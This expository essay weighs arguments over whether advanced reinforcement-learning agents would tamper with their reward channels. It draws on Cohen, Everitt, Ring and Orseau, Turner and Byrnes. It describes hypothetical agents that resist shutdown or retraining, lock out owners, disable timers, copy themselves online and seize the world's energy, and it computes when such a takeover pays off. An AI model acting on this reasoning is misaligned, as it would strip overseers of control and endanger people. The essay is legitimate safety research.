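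Supervision makes a test riskier, as it does tampering itself. If people might switch the agent off when they saw it holding up a sheet of paper, it would risk all its future reward, and that loss grows with the horizon just as the gain does. With the figures above, the test is not worthwhile at any horizon if the chance of a shutdown exceeds about one in 1,500. This holds only if every informative experiment looks suspicious, and Cohen doubts that operators could rule out all the easy ones. The agent might also get the same evidence by accident, without taking the risk, if a curtain blew across the lens.

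Sometimes no test is possible, for example because the agent has stopped receiving rewards. Cohen acknowledges in an appendix to the essay that his argument did not separately state that a test must be possible. He places this requirement under assumption 4 by treating an impossible test as infinitely expensive. An agent that could never settle the question would maximise a weighted average of the two models. Both give rewards between 0 and 1, so neither would overwhelm the other, and a capable enough agent could nearly satisfy both. It would guard a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and also devote vast resources to improving the world.

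Cohen quantified his doubts about each assumption. His estimates apply to extremely advanced agents whose developers don't try to avoid the assumptions, and he deliberately biased the estimates towards optimism.

| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses | at least 5% | 10% |
| 2. Values information | at least 40% | 40% |
| | at least 80% | 10% |
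| 3. No large bias against the proximal model | at least 35% | 25% |
| | at least 75% | 10% |
| 4. Cheap experiments | at least 30% | 30% |
| | at least 70% | 10% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, not based on measurements, but they do show that he expected exceptions to the argument. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that violates even one of its six assumptions, but he gave only a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent from such developers would violate at least one.

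### Marking some rewards as void

One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the designers hold the sheet of paper in front of the camera themselves a few times during training, and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. The agent would then have examples in which the camera's reading didn't match the box and the camera was wrong.

Cohen's answer supposes that the designers press a button to tell the agent that the current reward is void. The distal model needs no change, since under it the number on the paper was never the real reward. The proximal model must add a condition, so that reward equals the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. While the button is down, the agent sees no valid reward, so the proximal model can assign any value to those steps without contradiction. If pressing the button means that the true reward was anything except the number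 on the paper, the model can set that reward to 0.

Both models fit the data again, and the agent has also learned about a button. If it came to believe the amended proximal model, it would have a reason to stop people from pressing the button as well as to control the camera.

Cohen said that remedies like this might make the proximal model so complicated, relative to the distal one, that the agent would never consider it, and that he would like people to investigate. In the earlier arithmetic, if the extra clause added fifteen bits, the break-even horizon would rise from 2,500 steps to more than 80 million. But there may be a simpler rival model nearer to the agent. The rule "reward is whatever number the learning program accepts as valid" covers the camera and the button, and would cover any later safeguard without a clause for each. Voiding rewards penalises this rule much less than it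 penalises the rule about the camera.

### Reward as evidence

People usually distinguish an instrument from the thing it measures. Someone who holds a match under a thermometer doesn't conclude that the room has warmed up. Designers might therefore build an agent that treats its reward as evidence about some other quantity and tries to maximise that quantity. The experiment with the paper would show such an agent only that paper can make a camera give a false reading.

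Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how much an agent of this kind could learn. The world in their model has a finite number of states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The agent knows which state it is in and sees the observed reward there, but never the true reward. In most states $C_s$, which maps the true reward to the observed one, may leave the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in that state.

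Everitt and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the environment from the start. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem for the case in which every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. In that case, every policy's regret in its worst environment is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer.

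The proof pairs each environment with one in which every true reward $\dot R(s)$ becomes $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

An example with invented numbers shows where the half comes from. The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes in the kitchen. In one possible world, the reward observed in the kitchen is correct and the shower is really worth 0. In the mirror world, the reward observed in the shower is correct and the kitchen is really worth 0.2. The robot has ten steps.

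| How the robot spends ten steps | True reward if the kitchen is honest | True reward if the shower is honest | Regret in the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the kitchen | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| All in the shower | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Five in each | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The two true rewards in each row always add up to 10. The robot limits its regret best by splitting its time, but it still has half the maximum regret. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the two worlds always produce the same observations.

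The paper calls this result unsurprising, because if any kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. The second negative result is more informative. It assumes that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that many states have a high true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, for some sets of possible environments, an agent that treats reward as evidence does as badly in the worst case as one that maximises observed reward. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step in that case approaches $1-1/n$. For a hundred states this is 0.99, and the maximum possible regret is 1.

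After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one whose observed reward it considers the best sign of high true reward. This can fail because everything it has seen also fits a world with only two corrupt states, where the chosen state has the lowest true reward of all and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often an evidence-based agent would be so unlucky. Judged by its own starting beliefs, the agent does as well on average as any agent could. A plain reward maximiser, by contrast, seeks out inflated rewards, so its failures aren't just bad luck. Everitt and colleagues ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, and another had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of less than 0.01.

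### A second viewpoint

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state exaggerates its reward, the agent therefore never gets evidence to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen, where its sensor works, and ask a person what showering is worth.

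The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in state A and 1 in state B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if B is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if A is corrupt. Suppose instead that each state gives information about both rewards, and that in both states the agent receives a value of 0 for A and 1 for B. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can be certain of the true rewards.

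The general theorem requires that the agent can learn each state's reward either from at least one place that the designers have guaranteed to be safe, or from more than $2q$ places, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt places. In the second case a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most $q$ of the votes are wrong. If every state meets either condition, the agent can learn the entire true reward function in a finite expected time, and the average regret of an agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero.

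Some kinds of feedback meet these conditions better than others. A person in the laboratory can evaluate situations that happened elsewhere, and stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case because the supervisor's actions mostly give information about states only a few steps away.

Cohen doubts that richer feedback solves the problem by itself. He argues in the essay that an agent that has to learn its own model of the world will consider hypotheses on which its goal is just to control the physical source of its information, whatever form that information takes. For instance, if a person types laboratory evaluations at a keyboard, the hypothesis "the goal is whatever that person types" would fit every evaluation.

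The theorem doesn't contradict this, because its agent begins with knowledge that Cohen's agent lacks. The designers have told it which places are safe, or that no more than $q$ are corrupt, so it never considers that every source might be wrong in the same way. In Cohen's terms, that is a large bias against the proximal model, which an advanced agent is unlikely to have under assumption 3. The agent also has to aim for the true reward. An agent that maximises observed reward could learn from the person in the kitchen that showering was worthless and still go back to the shower.

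With both of these built in, the agent can learn a great deal from evidence about what its designers wanted, but evidence can't supply either of them. The proof also relies on corruption staying in one place. A faulty shower misleads the robot only while the robot stands in it, but a cloth over the robot's own lens would go with it into every room and spoil every viewpoint that depended on the camera. Everitt and colleagues list that case, in which the agent builds a delusion box around itself, among their open questions.

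## Would the agent stop once its reward is at the maximum?

Suppose the cleaning robot has hung its cloth over the lens and now gets a reward of 1 at every step. Nothing it does can raise the next reward, so it might sit in the dirty room from then on, useless but harmless. Or it might lock the door to keep out its owner, who will be home at six and would take the cloth down.

An agent that maximises a sum of future rewards might stop or might keep acting. If nothing could end the rewards, every action would be worth the same, and the robot would have no reason to prefer locking the door to sitting still. If something might end them and the robot can make that less likely, doing so raises the sum, even though the current reward is at its maximum. Tampering tends to create such a threat, because most people would get rid of a cleaning robot that had stopped cleaning.

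*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article about Cohen and colleagues' argument, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and becomes hooked on the result, "much like a heroin addict". An agent that controls its own reward can still reason as well as before, so this one might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. The familiar comparison with drug addiction makes it easier to imagine a passive robot instead.

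### When something can overwrite the agent

In the delusion-box model described so far, the agent risks nothing by using the box, because nothing can switch it off or alter it. Ring and Orseau then remove that protection by putting the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever code is there. The agent can now "die" without any damage to a body, if something changes its code so that it no longer pursues its utility.

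For comparison, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" defines a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its code is the original code and 0 otherwise, regardless of reward. According to the paper's Statement 6, in a special case the optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

The special case assumes that the agent's code can only ever be the original reward-seeker or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. The agent must still be able to see the true reward among its other observations, so that it doesn't lose this information when it fakes the reward. Both agents count the same fixed number of future steps and plan with full knowledge of the environment, so neither has to learn.

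While the original code is running, the agent sets the box to 1, because that is optimal, and receives a reward of 1. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps when the code is intact. The two agents give every possible future the same score, so the same actions are best for both.

The equivalence holds only because the simpleton that replaces the agent doesn't keep the box at 1. Ring and Orseau's agent judges the whole future by its original utility function, whatever program is running by then, so the reward-seeker would have lost nothing if its replacement had kept the box at 1. It protects its code only because its supply of reward depends on that code.

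A survival agent doesn't have to be aggressive. If nothing threatens it, it has no reason to do anything in particular, and if it is still learning, it may become timid. In one of the paper's examples, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it wouldn't find out if the danger had passed.

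Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to reach a safe state before using its box, because it has to blind itself to use it. A reward-seeker can still watch for danger while the box supplies its reward. They think that real reward-seekers with access to a box could behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", but they haven't shown this for learning agents in richer worlds.

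### What a lower risk is worth

Some arithmetic, which is not from any of the papers, shows how strong the motive for defence can be. Suppose the agent has control of its sensor and gets 1 at every step, but at each step there is a probability $p$ that something ends its rewards for good. A reward that lies $t$ steps beyond the next one counts for $\gamma^t$ and arrives with probability $(1-p)^t$, so the total is

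$$1+\gamma(1-p)+\gamma^2(1-p)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

| Chance of interruption per step, $p$ | Total value at $\gamma=0.99$ | Total value at $\gamma=0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.00001 | 99.9 | 9,091 |
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

The current reward is 1 in every row, so an agent that counted only its next reward would be indifferent between them. For the agent with a discount factor of 0.9999, cutting the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplies the total by more than five. It would go about 1,500 steps without any reward to get that reduction, while the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would go only seven.

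Further cuts to the risk of losing reward bring smaller gains, because the total discounted reward can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Cohen argues that a maximiser takes even a tiny gain if it gives up nothing to get it. On the podcast Hear This Idea, a host suggested that the agent could just seal itself in, show its camera plenty of pieces of paper and keep people out. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came, and said the agent would raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ if it could.

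Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that more energy can always reduce some remaining risk to the camera, whether from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. They conclude that people would be competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth. This could be fatal even if the agent bore people no ill will, because people need some of that energy to grow food.

### Costs and short horizons

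The conclusion that the agent would want all the energy depends on its objective not penalising energy use. Cohen grants that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but says it is unclear how to build that intuition into an agent. Subtracting a penalty for energy use from the reward may not work, because the agent already controls the reward and could also tamper with the meter that records its consumption.

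If designers could impose a penalty that the agent could not tamper with, it would limit the agent's expansion. Suppose defence takes a fixed share of every future reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up at most about 8 per cent of its reward to cut the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001, and less than 1 per cent for the next tenfold cut. At 0.9999, the corresponding limits are 82 and 45 per cent. Both agents eventually stop expanding, but the more patient one may have taken a great deal by then.

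Defence can also be dangerous. The improvement in Cohen's million-year example is worth less than one chance in a million of keeping the reward, so if building the comet shield carried a one-in-a-million risk of wrecking the camera, the agent would do better not to build it. A nearly secure agent could therefore be quite conservative, but this would do little to reassure people if they are the reason the agent isn't yet secure.

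Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way. He doubts that an agent concerned only with the next hour would try to take over the world, since an hour is hardly long enough. However, he points out that the agent might be able to extend the period it cares about. If that period ends when a timer goes off, the agent could gain a longer future by disabling the timer. Designers would then need to ask how long that would take, which may be much less time than taking over the world would.

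### Could it win?

Two assumptions in Cohen's argument concern whether an agent that wants more control could get it. Assumption 5 is that, for an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would probably give it control of the world. Cohen adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover it. Assumption 6 is that such an agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that can be won. Here, the game is the contest with people over energy.

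An agent with a longer horizon needs a lower chance of success to make a takeover worthwhile. Suppose an agent faces an interruption risk of 0.001 and could cut this to 0.0001 by seizing control, but would lose everything if the attempt failed. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 92 per cent. At 0.9999, a chance of 18 per cent is enough, so a patient agent might attempt a takeover that would probably fail. The argument that the agent would try does not depend on Assumption 6, which is needed to show that people would lose.

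"Winning" also has a clearer meaning in chess than in a contest over resources. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (Ismail, 2022) extends assumption 6 to games in which both sides can gain by cooperating. The competition for energy looks partly like such a game, since the last few joules are worth almost nothing to the agent but may save someone's life. A bargain could be better for both sides than a fight, and negotiation was one of Ring and Orseau's routes to safety. But the agent has a reason to bargain only while people can still threaten its reward.

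Ismail also proves that skill doesn't guarantee that the machine will be superior under every condition. He calls a machine superhuman if it outperforms a human in some two-player game, is never outperformed in any, and can do at least as well as the human average in all of them. No machine can meet this definition if the human can look up its strategy throughout the game, as one might consult a chess engine, always chooses the best reply, and can't be predicted perfectly. The theorem is about idealised games, and an agent guarding its camera would have good reason to hide its strategy. Still, the theorem suggests that assumption 6 depends on whether each side can see the other's plans, as well as on which side is cleverer.

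People might instead recruit other advanced agents to guard against the dangerous one. Cohen replies that guards for which assumptions 1 to 4 hold would also seize their own reward channels if they could. The strongest agent could offer to build a helper that takes over the world and gives all of them maximal reward forever, and he sees no reason for the guards to refuse. Two equally capable agents would have a similar reason to cooperate, because a shield against comets would protect both their cameras.

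This seems right if the guards trust the offer. A reward maximiser that accepts it gives up its power to resist, and then depends on the stronger agent to keep its word. But once the defences are in place, the stronger agent would need very little energy to provide another agent's reward, much less than it would need to feed the human population.

One of the hosts proposed adding a second agent whose only goal is to thwart the first. Cohen compared this to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court and hoping the balls always collide above the basket. A slip by either player ends the stalemate. The host added that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that taking over the world is very hard, but doubted that two rival systems would stay evenly matched. For example, if both worked by sending text to people, the one people stopped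 trusting would lose most of its influence.

### Editing the code instead

A more basic objection from the same interview is that the agent could avoid the contest by setting its own reward to the maximum and stopping there. An agent advanced enough to build a comet defence is surely advanced enough to change its own program, and rewriting a line of code looks much easier than seizing the world.

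Cohen's reply depends on where the agent thinks its reward comes from. If it believes that reward is the number the camera records, editing the code doesn't improve that number, so the agent has no reason to do it. If it believes that reward is the value in a certain memory cell, the edit does help, but people might notice the next day and shut the computer down. The agent would still have to stop them from doing that, overwriting the cell or running a different program.

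Cohen also thinks that an agent whose reward is already nearly certain would be wary of untried steps such as breaking open its own computer. A host compared this to a person operating on their own brain. His co-host thought the analogy was weak, because editing one's own code probably takes less sophistication than taking over the world. Cohen agreed that editing the code would be easier, but repeated that the agent would need to take over the world too.

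I find no gap in this reply for an agent with a long horizon, but it assumes that the agent can hold off its owners. An agent that could edit its memory but couldn't hold them off would expect to receive maximum reward briefly and then be shut down. It might get more reward in total by leaving the memory cell alone and continuing to work. Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents too weak to take over, since people would switch them off for doing anything that looked bad.

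The hosts also asked whether the agent could erase its memory of the times when it got less than the maximum reward. Cohen answered that this wouldn't bring more reward under any model of the world consistent with the agent's past data. The hosts then asked whether the agent could edit itself to believe that only the magic box's number mattered, as its designers had wanted. It would then be discarding hypotheses that its evidence hadn't ruled out, and if one of them was correct, it would forgo the reward. The agent judges each edit by its present standard, so it won't adopt a new standard just because the new one is easier to satisfy.

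### From control to catastrophe

A commenter on Cohen's follow-up essay could see how the six assumptions might lead an agent to intervene in its reward, but not how they led to catastrophe without further assumptions. Cohen replied to the commenter's other points but not to this one, so his answer has to be inferred from what he says elsewhere about horizons and energy.

The reader is right about the list alone. Assumptions 5 and 6 imply that the agent can win control, but not that it will then take the energy people need. For that, the agent must also care about a long future, it must be able to turn extra energy into extra safety more or less indefinitely, and taking the energy must sacrifice little that the agent values. Cohen does supply these premises. He treats a short horizon as a failure of assumption 4, since a test then takes up more of the time the agent cares about, and he uses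 the comet to argue for the other two. But the last premise is a claim about how developers will build agents, and the comet doesn't establish it.

One of the hosts wondered whether the argument depended mostly on the risk of interruption, and rather little on the agent's mistaken idea of its reward. Even an agent that wanted to raise the number on the magic box itself might seek power so that nobody could stop it. Cohen agreed that it might, but said that if the box is always right, this would be good behaviour by definition. He then considered replacing the box with a person who types in how satisfied they are. If the agent wants that person to be satisfied, it has a reason not to take over the world, because the person might hate that. An agent that wants only the typed number can take over the keyboard, and the person's feelings then matter to it only if they lead to interference.

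## Do trained systems aim at reward at all?

Every argument so far starts from an agent that maximises reward. AIXI does so by definition, and so does Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker. But developers don't write that aim into a trained system. They write a procedure that uses reward to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, and the network's aims, if it has any, result from those adjustments. A cleaning robot trained this way might aim at reward, at clean floors, or at pictures of clean floors.

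*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues that trained systems mostly won't aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. The robot is a reward optimiser if it would choose a dirty room with a full score over a clean room with a score of zero. The definition concerns only choices, so the robot could meet it without any internal representation of reward.

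Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its reward channel and kill everyone in the process. He thinks this has little practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method whose products approach AIXI. He allows that trained agents may care about reward to some extent, as people do, but he doesn't expect it to be their main motive. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These algorithms build no model of the environment to plan with, and they adjust the policy directly, making actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them.

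### What a reward does to the network

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which then works out which thoughts and decisions led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite", and none of them has to be about reward.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. Suppose a robot has received these updates only while dealing with rubbish, and then learns that a certain button also delivers them. If it pressed the button, the update would make it press the button more often in future. Turner asks why the robot would want that, since its training has only strengthened thoughts about rubbish.

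The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients. The corrected version is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which is all the argument needs. The REINFORCE update shows why:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

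Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, $b$ is the usual reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The formula includes only the action the agent took. If the robot has never covered its lens, the reward for doing so has never entered the calculation, however large it is. Other updates may still change the probability of covering the lens as a side effect, but that reward has no influence on the change.

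Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each episode, or complete run of its task. The chance that it tampers at least once in 10,000 episodes is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01,$$

or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, training ends without a single update in favour of tampering.

A single chance episode of tampering wouldn't establish a habit either. Suppose honest work earns the usual 0.6, tampering earns 1, the step size is 0.25, and one adjustable number sets the log-odds of tampering. Each instance of tampering then adds about 0.1 to that number, which raises the odds by about a tenth. The first instance takes a million episodes on average, the second takes about 905,000 more, and the waits keep getting shorter. Tampering becomes as likely as honest work only after about ten million episodes.

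But the sensor is well protected only while tampering stays rare, because the result is very sensitive to the starting probability. If the robot begins with a one-in-a-thousand chance of tampering, the same arithmetic gives about ten thousand episodes.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but they don't rule out this kind of luck in real agents, because the guarantee depends on covering every state. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and passes high values back to neighbouring states until the table settles. Turner points out that if people learned like this, a large enough reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would send everyone travelling to get it. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so designers won't build agents that explore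 like that.

Turner accepts that if the robot hit the reward button by accident early in training, it would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing it would do. That is sensible, but it means that his prediction depends partly on what the designers leave within reach.

### Doesn't training select for reward?

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who aim at genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally.

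This reply is convincing as long as reward always matches task performance during training. If covering the lens earns high reward in even a few training rooms, and the robot discovers this, a policy that pursues reward will outscore one that pursues clean floors. Training then favours the policy that pursues reward, though only slightly if such rooms are rare.

Turner also reports a dispute with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who cited Cohen and colleagues' paper in a talk about the dangers of reinforcement learning. A commenter suggested that the two meant different things, since training can be designed to increase reward without producing a policy that aims at reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the trained policy. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees with Turner's narrower point that being trained with reward doesn't by definition make a system pursue it.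 But he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and says the essay's main point is compatible with them.

### Systems that already know about reward

In 2022 Turner thought an agent would start to think about reward only after it had acquired other aims, much as people come to value their friends long before they learn how the brain's reward system works. He noted that he hadn't analysed systems that begin as language models.

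Language models posed a problem for Turner's argument about the order of learning. They learn from a huge collection of text before reinforcement learning starts, so they already have the concept of reward, and training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner withdrew the argument for this reason in December 2025. He now thought reward optimisers were more likely than he had in 2022, partly because a model that has read many stories about reward-seeking AI might learn to imitate it. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

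In the arithmetic above, prior knowledge of tampering may raise its starting probability from one in a million to a level high enough for training to reinforce. Such knowledge also makes "model-free" training less protective than the term suggests, because the term describes the training algorithm and not the resulting network. PPO builds no model of the world, but a language model trained with PPO may still reason its way to an action it has never tried.

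### How a planner scores its plans

A planner with a model of the world can discover tampering without trying it first. The robot's model may predict that a cloth over the lens would produce a picture without dirt, and that such a picture brings a reward of 1. From these two predictions, the robot can work out the value of covering the lens before it has ever touched a cloth.

Steven Byrnes, who studies what the human brain can tell us about future AI, argues in *Reward button alignment* (2025) that this kind of foresight is possible. AlphaZero needed millions of rewards before it played Go well, but he doesn't think all reinforcement learning needs so many. People reached the moon without millions of attempts, and someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan to go back, book a table and work out which bus to take during roadworks.

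A planner still needs a way to score its plans. If it scores them by predicted reward, the arguments about the delusion box apply to it directly. Byrnes expects advanced agents to use a learned value function instead. This function estimates how good a plan or situation is, and training keeps adjusting it to match the rewards that follow. In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, he stresses that the value function evaluates a plan before any reward arrives. It can therefore disagree with the reward function about something the agent has never done. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score the drug as good if they took it, but their value function scores the plan of taking it as bad.

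What such an agent comes to want depends mostly on what it notices just before a reward. Byrnes imagines designers who connect the reward function to a physical button and show the agent video of them pressing it. They first let it learn about the world, and they weaken or remove competing sources of reward, such as curiosity. After a few presses, he thinks, the agent would want the button pressed, much as a person wants an addictive drug after trying it. Telling the agent about the button wouldn't be enough. He calls the plan terrible because a powerful enough agent would seize the button and probably want to wipe out people who might interfere.

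This agent wants the button to be pressed, which isn't quite the same as wanting reward. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't necessarily break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it knew exactly how the wiring worked. But if it did so once, its value function would adjust and it would want to do it again.

The designers could also hide the button. Byrnes describes pausing the agent each time it sends an email, scoring the email, and restarting the agent with the reward already delivered. The agent would see no button press that it could come to want, so it would find sending a good email satisfying. He doesn't trust this plan either, and expects the agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

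Byrnes sees no contradiction between his position and Turner's. Turner denies that every agent must come to want the reward button, and Byrnes claims that designers can produce an agent that does. Together, their positions suggest that a trained agent could come to aim at the floor, the picture, the button or the signal, depending on its history.

Byrnes warns that if training continues after the agent becomes competent, it tends to fit the value function too closely to the reward function, until the agent exploits errors in the reward function, with wireheading as a special case. He has no neat solution. Designers could stop adjusting the value function at some point, but then the agent's aims would depend on the order in which it happened to learn things and on how it extended old concepts to new situations.

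### Games that the agent has never seen

Cohen argues in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that a broadly competent agent would have to pursue reward deliberately. In his example, an agent playing unfamiliar video games must find out what earns points before it can do well. Training on such games selects for policies that reason about the source of reward.

Cohen put this example to his critics on Twitter. They replied that the agent could, like people, start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revise them as it plays. Cohen answered that when reward is the measure of success, finding out what causes success is the same as finding out what causes reward. He argued that an agent that had learned this strategy for new games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it worked there too. He reports no further reply in his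 essay.

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, and Turner's account of training supports it. The agent would act on theories about reward, those actions would earn more reward than usual, and the updates would reinforce them. The argument is weaker where it claims that success and reward are the same. "Find out what counts as winning and do it" and "find out what brings reward and do it" lead to identical play in any game that the player can't tamper with. If every training game is like that, training can't favour either rule, for the same reason that ordinary experience couldn't distinguish the box from the camera.

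### Reward as an end or a means

Readers of Cohen's essay objected that understanding reward is different from wanting it. One described a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more intense than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Similarly, an agent could pursue a high score because it likes games or is competitive, without valuing reward for its own sake.

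Cohen replied that the agent's deeper motive doesn't affect the analysis. If an agent uses reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimising reward, whatever its ultimate reason. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably end up in jail if he tried to enter the White House. One can predict that without knowing why he wanted to go in.

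Another reader pointed out that the comparison fails because a player who wants to win a game doesn't want a high score that comes from cheating. The player behaves like a reward maximiser only if "reward" means the score it would have got without cheating. This difference matters in the case Cohen's argument is about, where the robot holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of its camera. An agent that values reward has then succeeded, while an agent that uses reward as evidence of something else has made that evidence unreliable. Cohen's reply works for everything up to that point, including learning how the camera works.

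### Are people a fair comparison?

Much of Turner's case rests on the example of people, who learn from reward signals in the brain but mostly don't devote their lives to obtaining them. Cohen objects that people aren't pure reinforcement learners. Infants have instincts that no reward has taught them, and people feel attracted to others before any romantic contact. If many human goals are genetic, people's failure to maximise dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, is unsurprising and is little evidence about a machine whose only source of goals is reward. Cohen suspects that people also have instincts against some shortcuts to reward. For example, they find it disgusting and pointless to chew food and spit it out when they are already full.

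Cohen's critics had argued that the genome can hardly build in a fear of death, because each brain learns its own concept of death and the genome contains no information about where in the brain that concept will form. Cohen answered that genes evidently do something similar with sexual attraction, however hard it may look. A commenter replied that he had misread the theory, which includes hard-coded reward circuits and a second kind of learning, based on prediction. In that theory, genes produce instincts by shaping what the brain finds rewarding. For instance, an innate reward for the sight of certain bodies could explain attraction before physical contact.

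Even if the commenter is right, humans show only that a learner can be very capable without making its reward signal its main goal. The brain's reward circuits are not random, so a programmer who writes a simple reward function may not get the same result.

People also aren't as indifferent to reward as the argument requires. Turner guesses in a footnote that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward, but if pleasure counts as reward, people who choose this way are reward optimisers by his own definition, at least for pizza. Most people have no easy and lasting way to stimulate their reward system directly. Olds's rats had one and used it for hours, but they had already felt the current, so their behaviour fits Turner's and Byrnes's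 accounts as well as it fits Cohen's.

### Tampering to keep other goals

Turner gives another reason why an intelligent agent might leave the reward button alone. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. It would then leave the rubbish where it was, so pressing the button is a bad plan by the robot's current standards.

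But the same foresight gives the robot a reason to take the button away from everyone else. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in one of its footnotes that an AI would probably try to control the button so that nobody could use it to give the AI values it would reject. He considers this seeking power, not reward. So Turner's side and Cohen's both think a capable agent may interfere with its reward process, but they disagree about why.

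Suppose the robot has come to value clean floors, and its owner decides she would rather have a quiet house. She starts rewarding silence, and each update makes the robot a little less likely to vacuum. A robot that foresaw this could hold its reward at any constant value, such as 0 or 1. Every action would then earn the usual reward, so $R-b$ in the REINFORCE formula would be zero and the updates would stop.

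People sometimes tamper with their own reward to get less of it, which no reward maximiser would do. Byrnes mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. He describes them as editing their reward function to agree with their value function.

The immediate result for the owner is much the same, because she can no longer correct the robot. But a robot that tampers to protect its goals still cleans the floor, and it loses its reason to tamper if it learns that nobody will ever retrain it. Whether its behaviour is acceptable then depends on how good its locked-in goals are.

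### What would tell the views apart?

Turner's definition suggests a direct test, and in December 2025 he set out what result would prove him wrong. In varied settings, a system would have to choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, since finding an unintended way to pass a test doesn't count. And this behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training examples of doing so.

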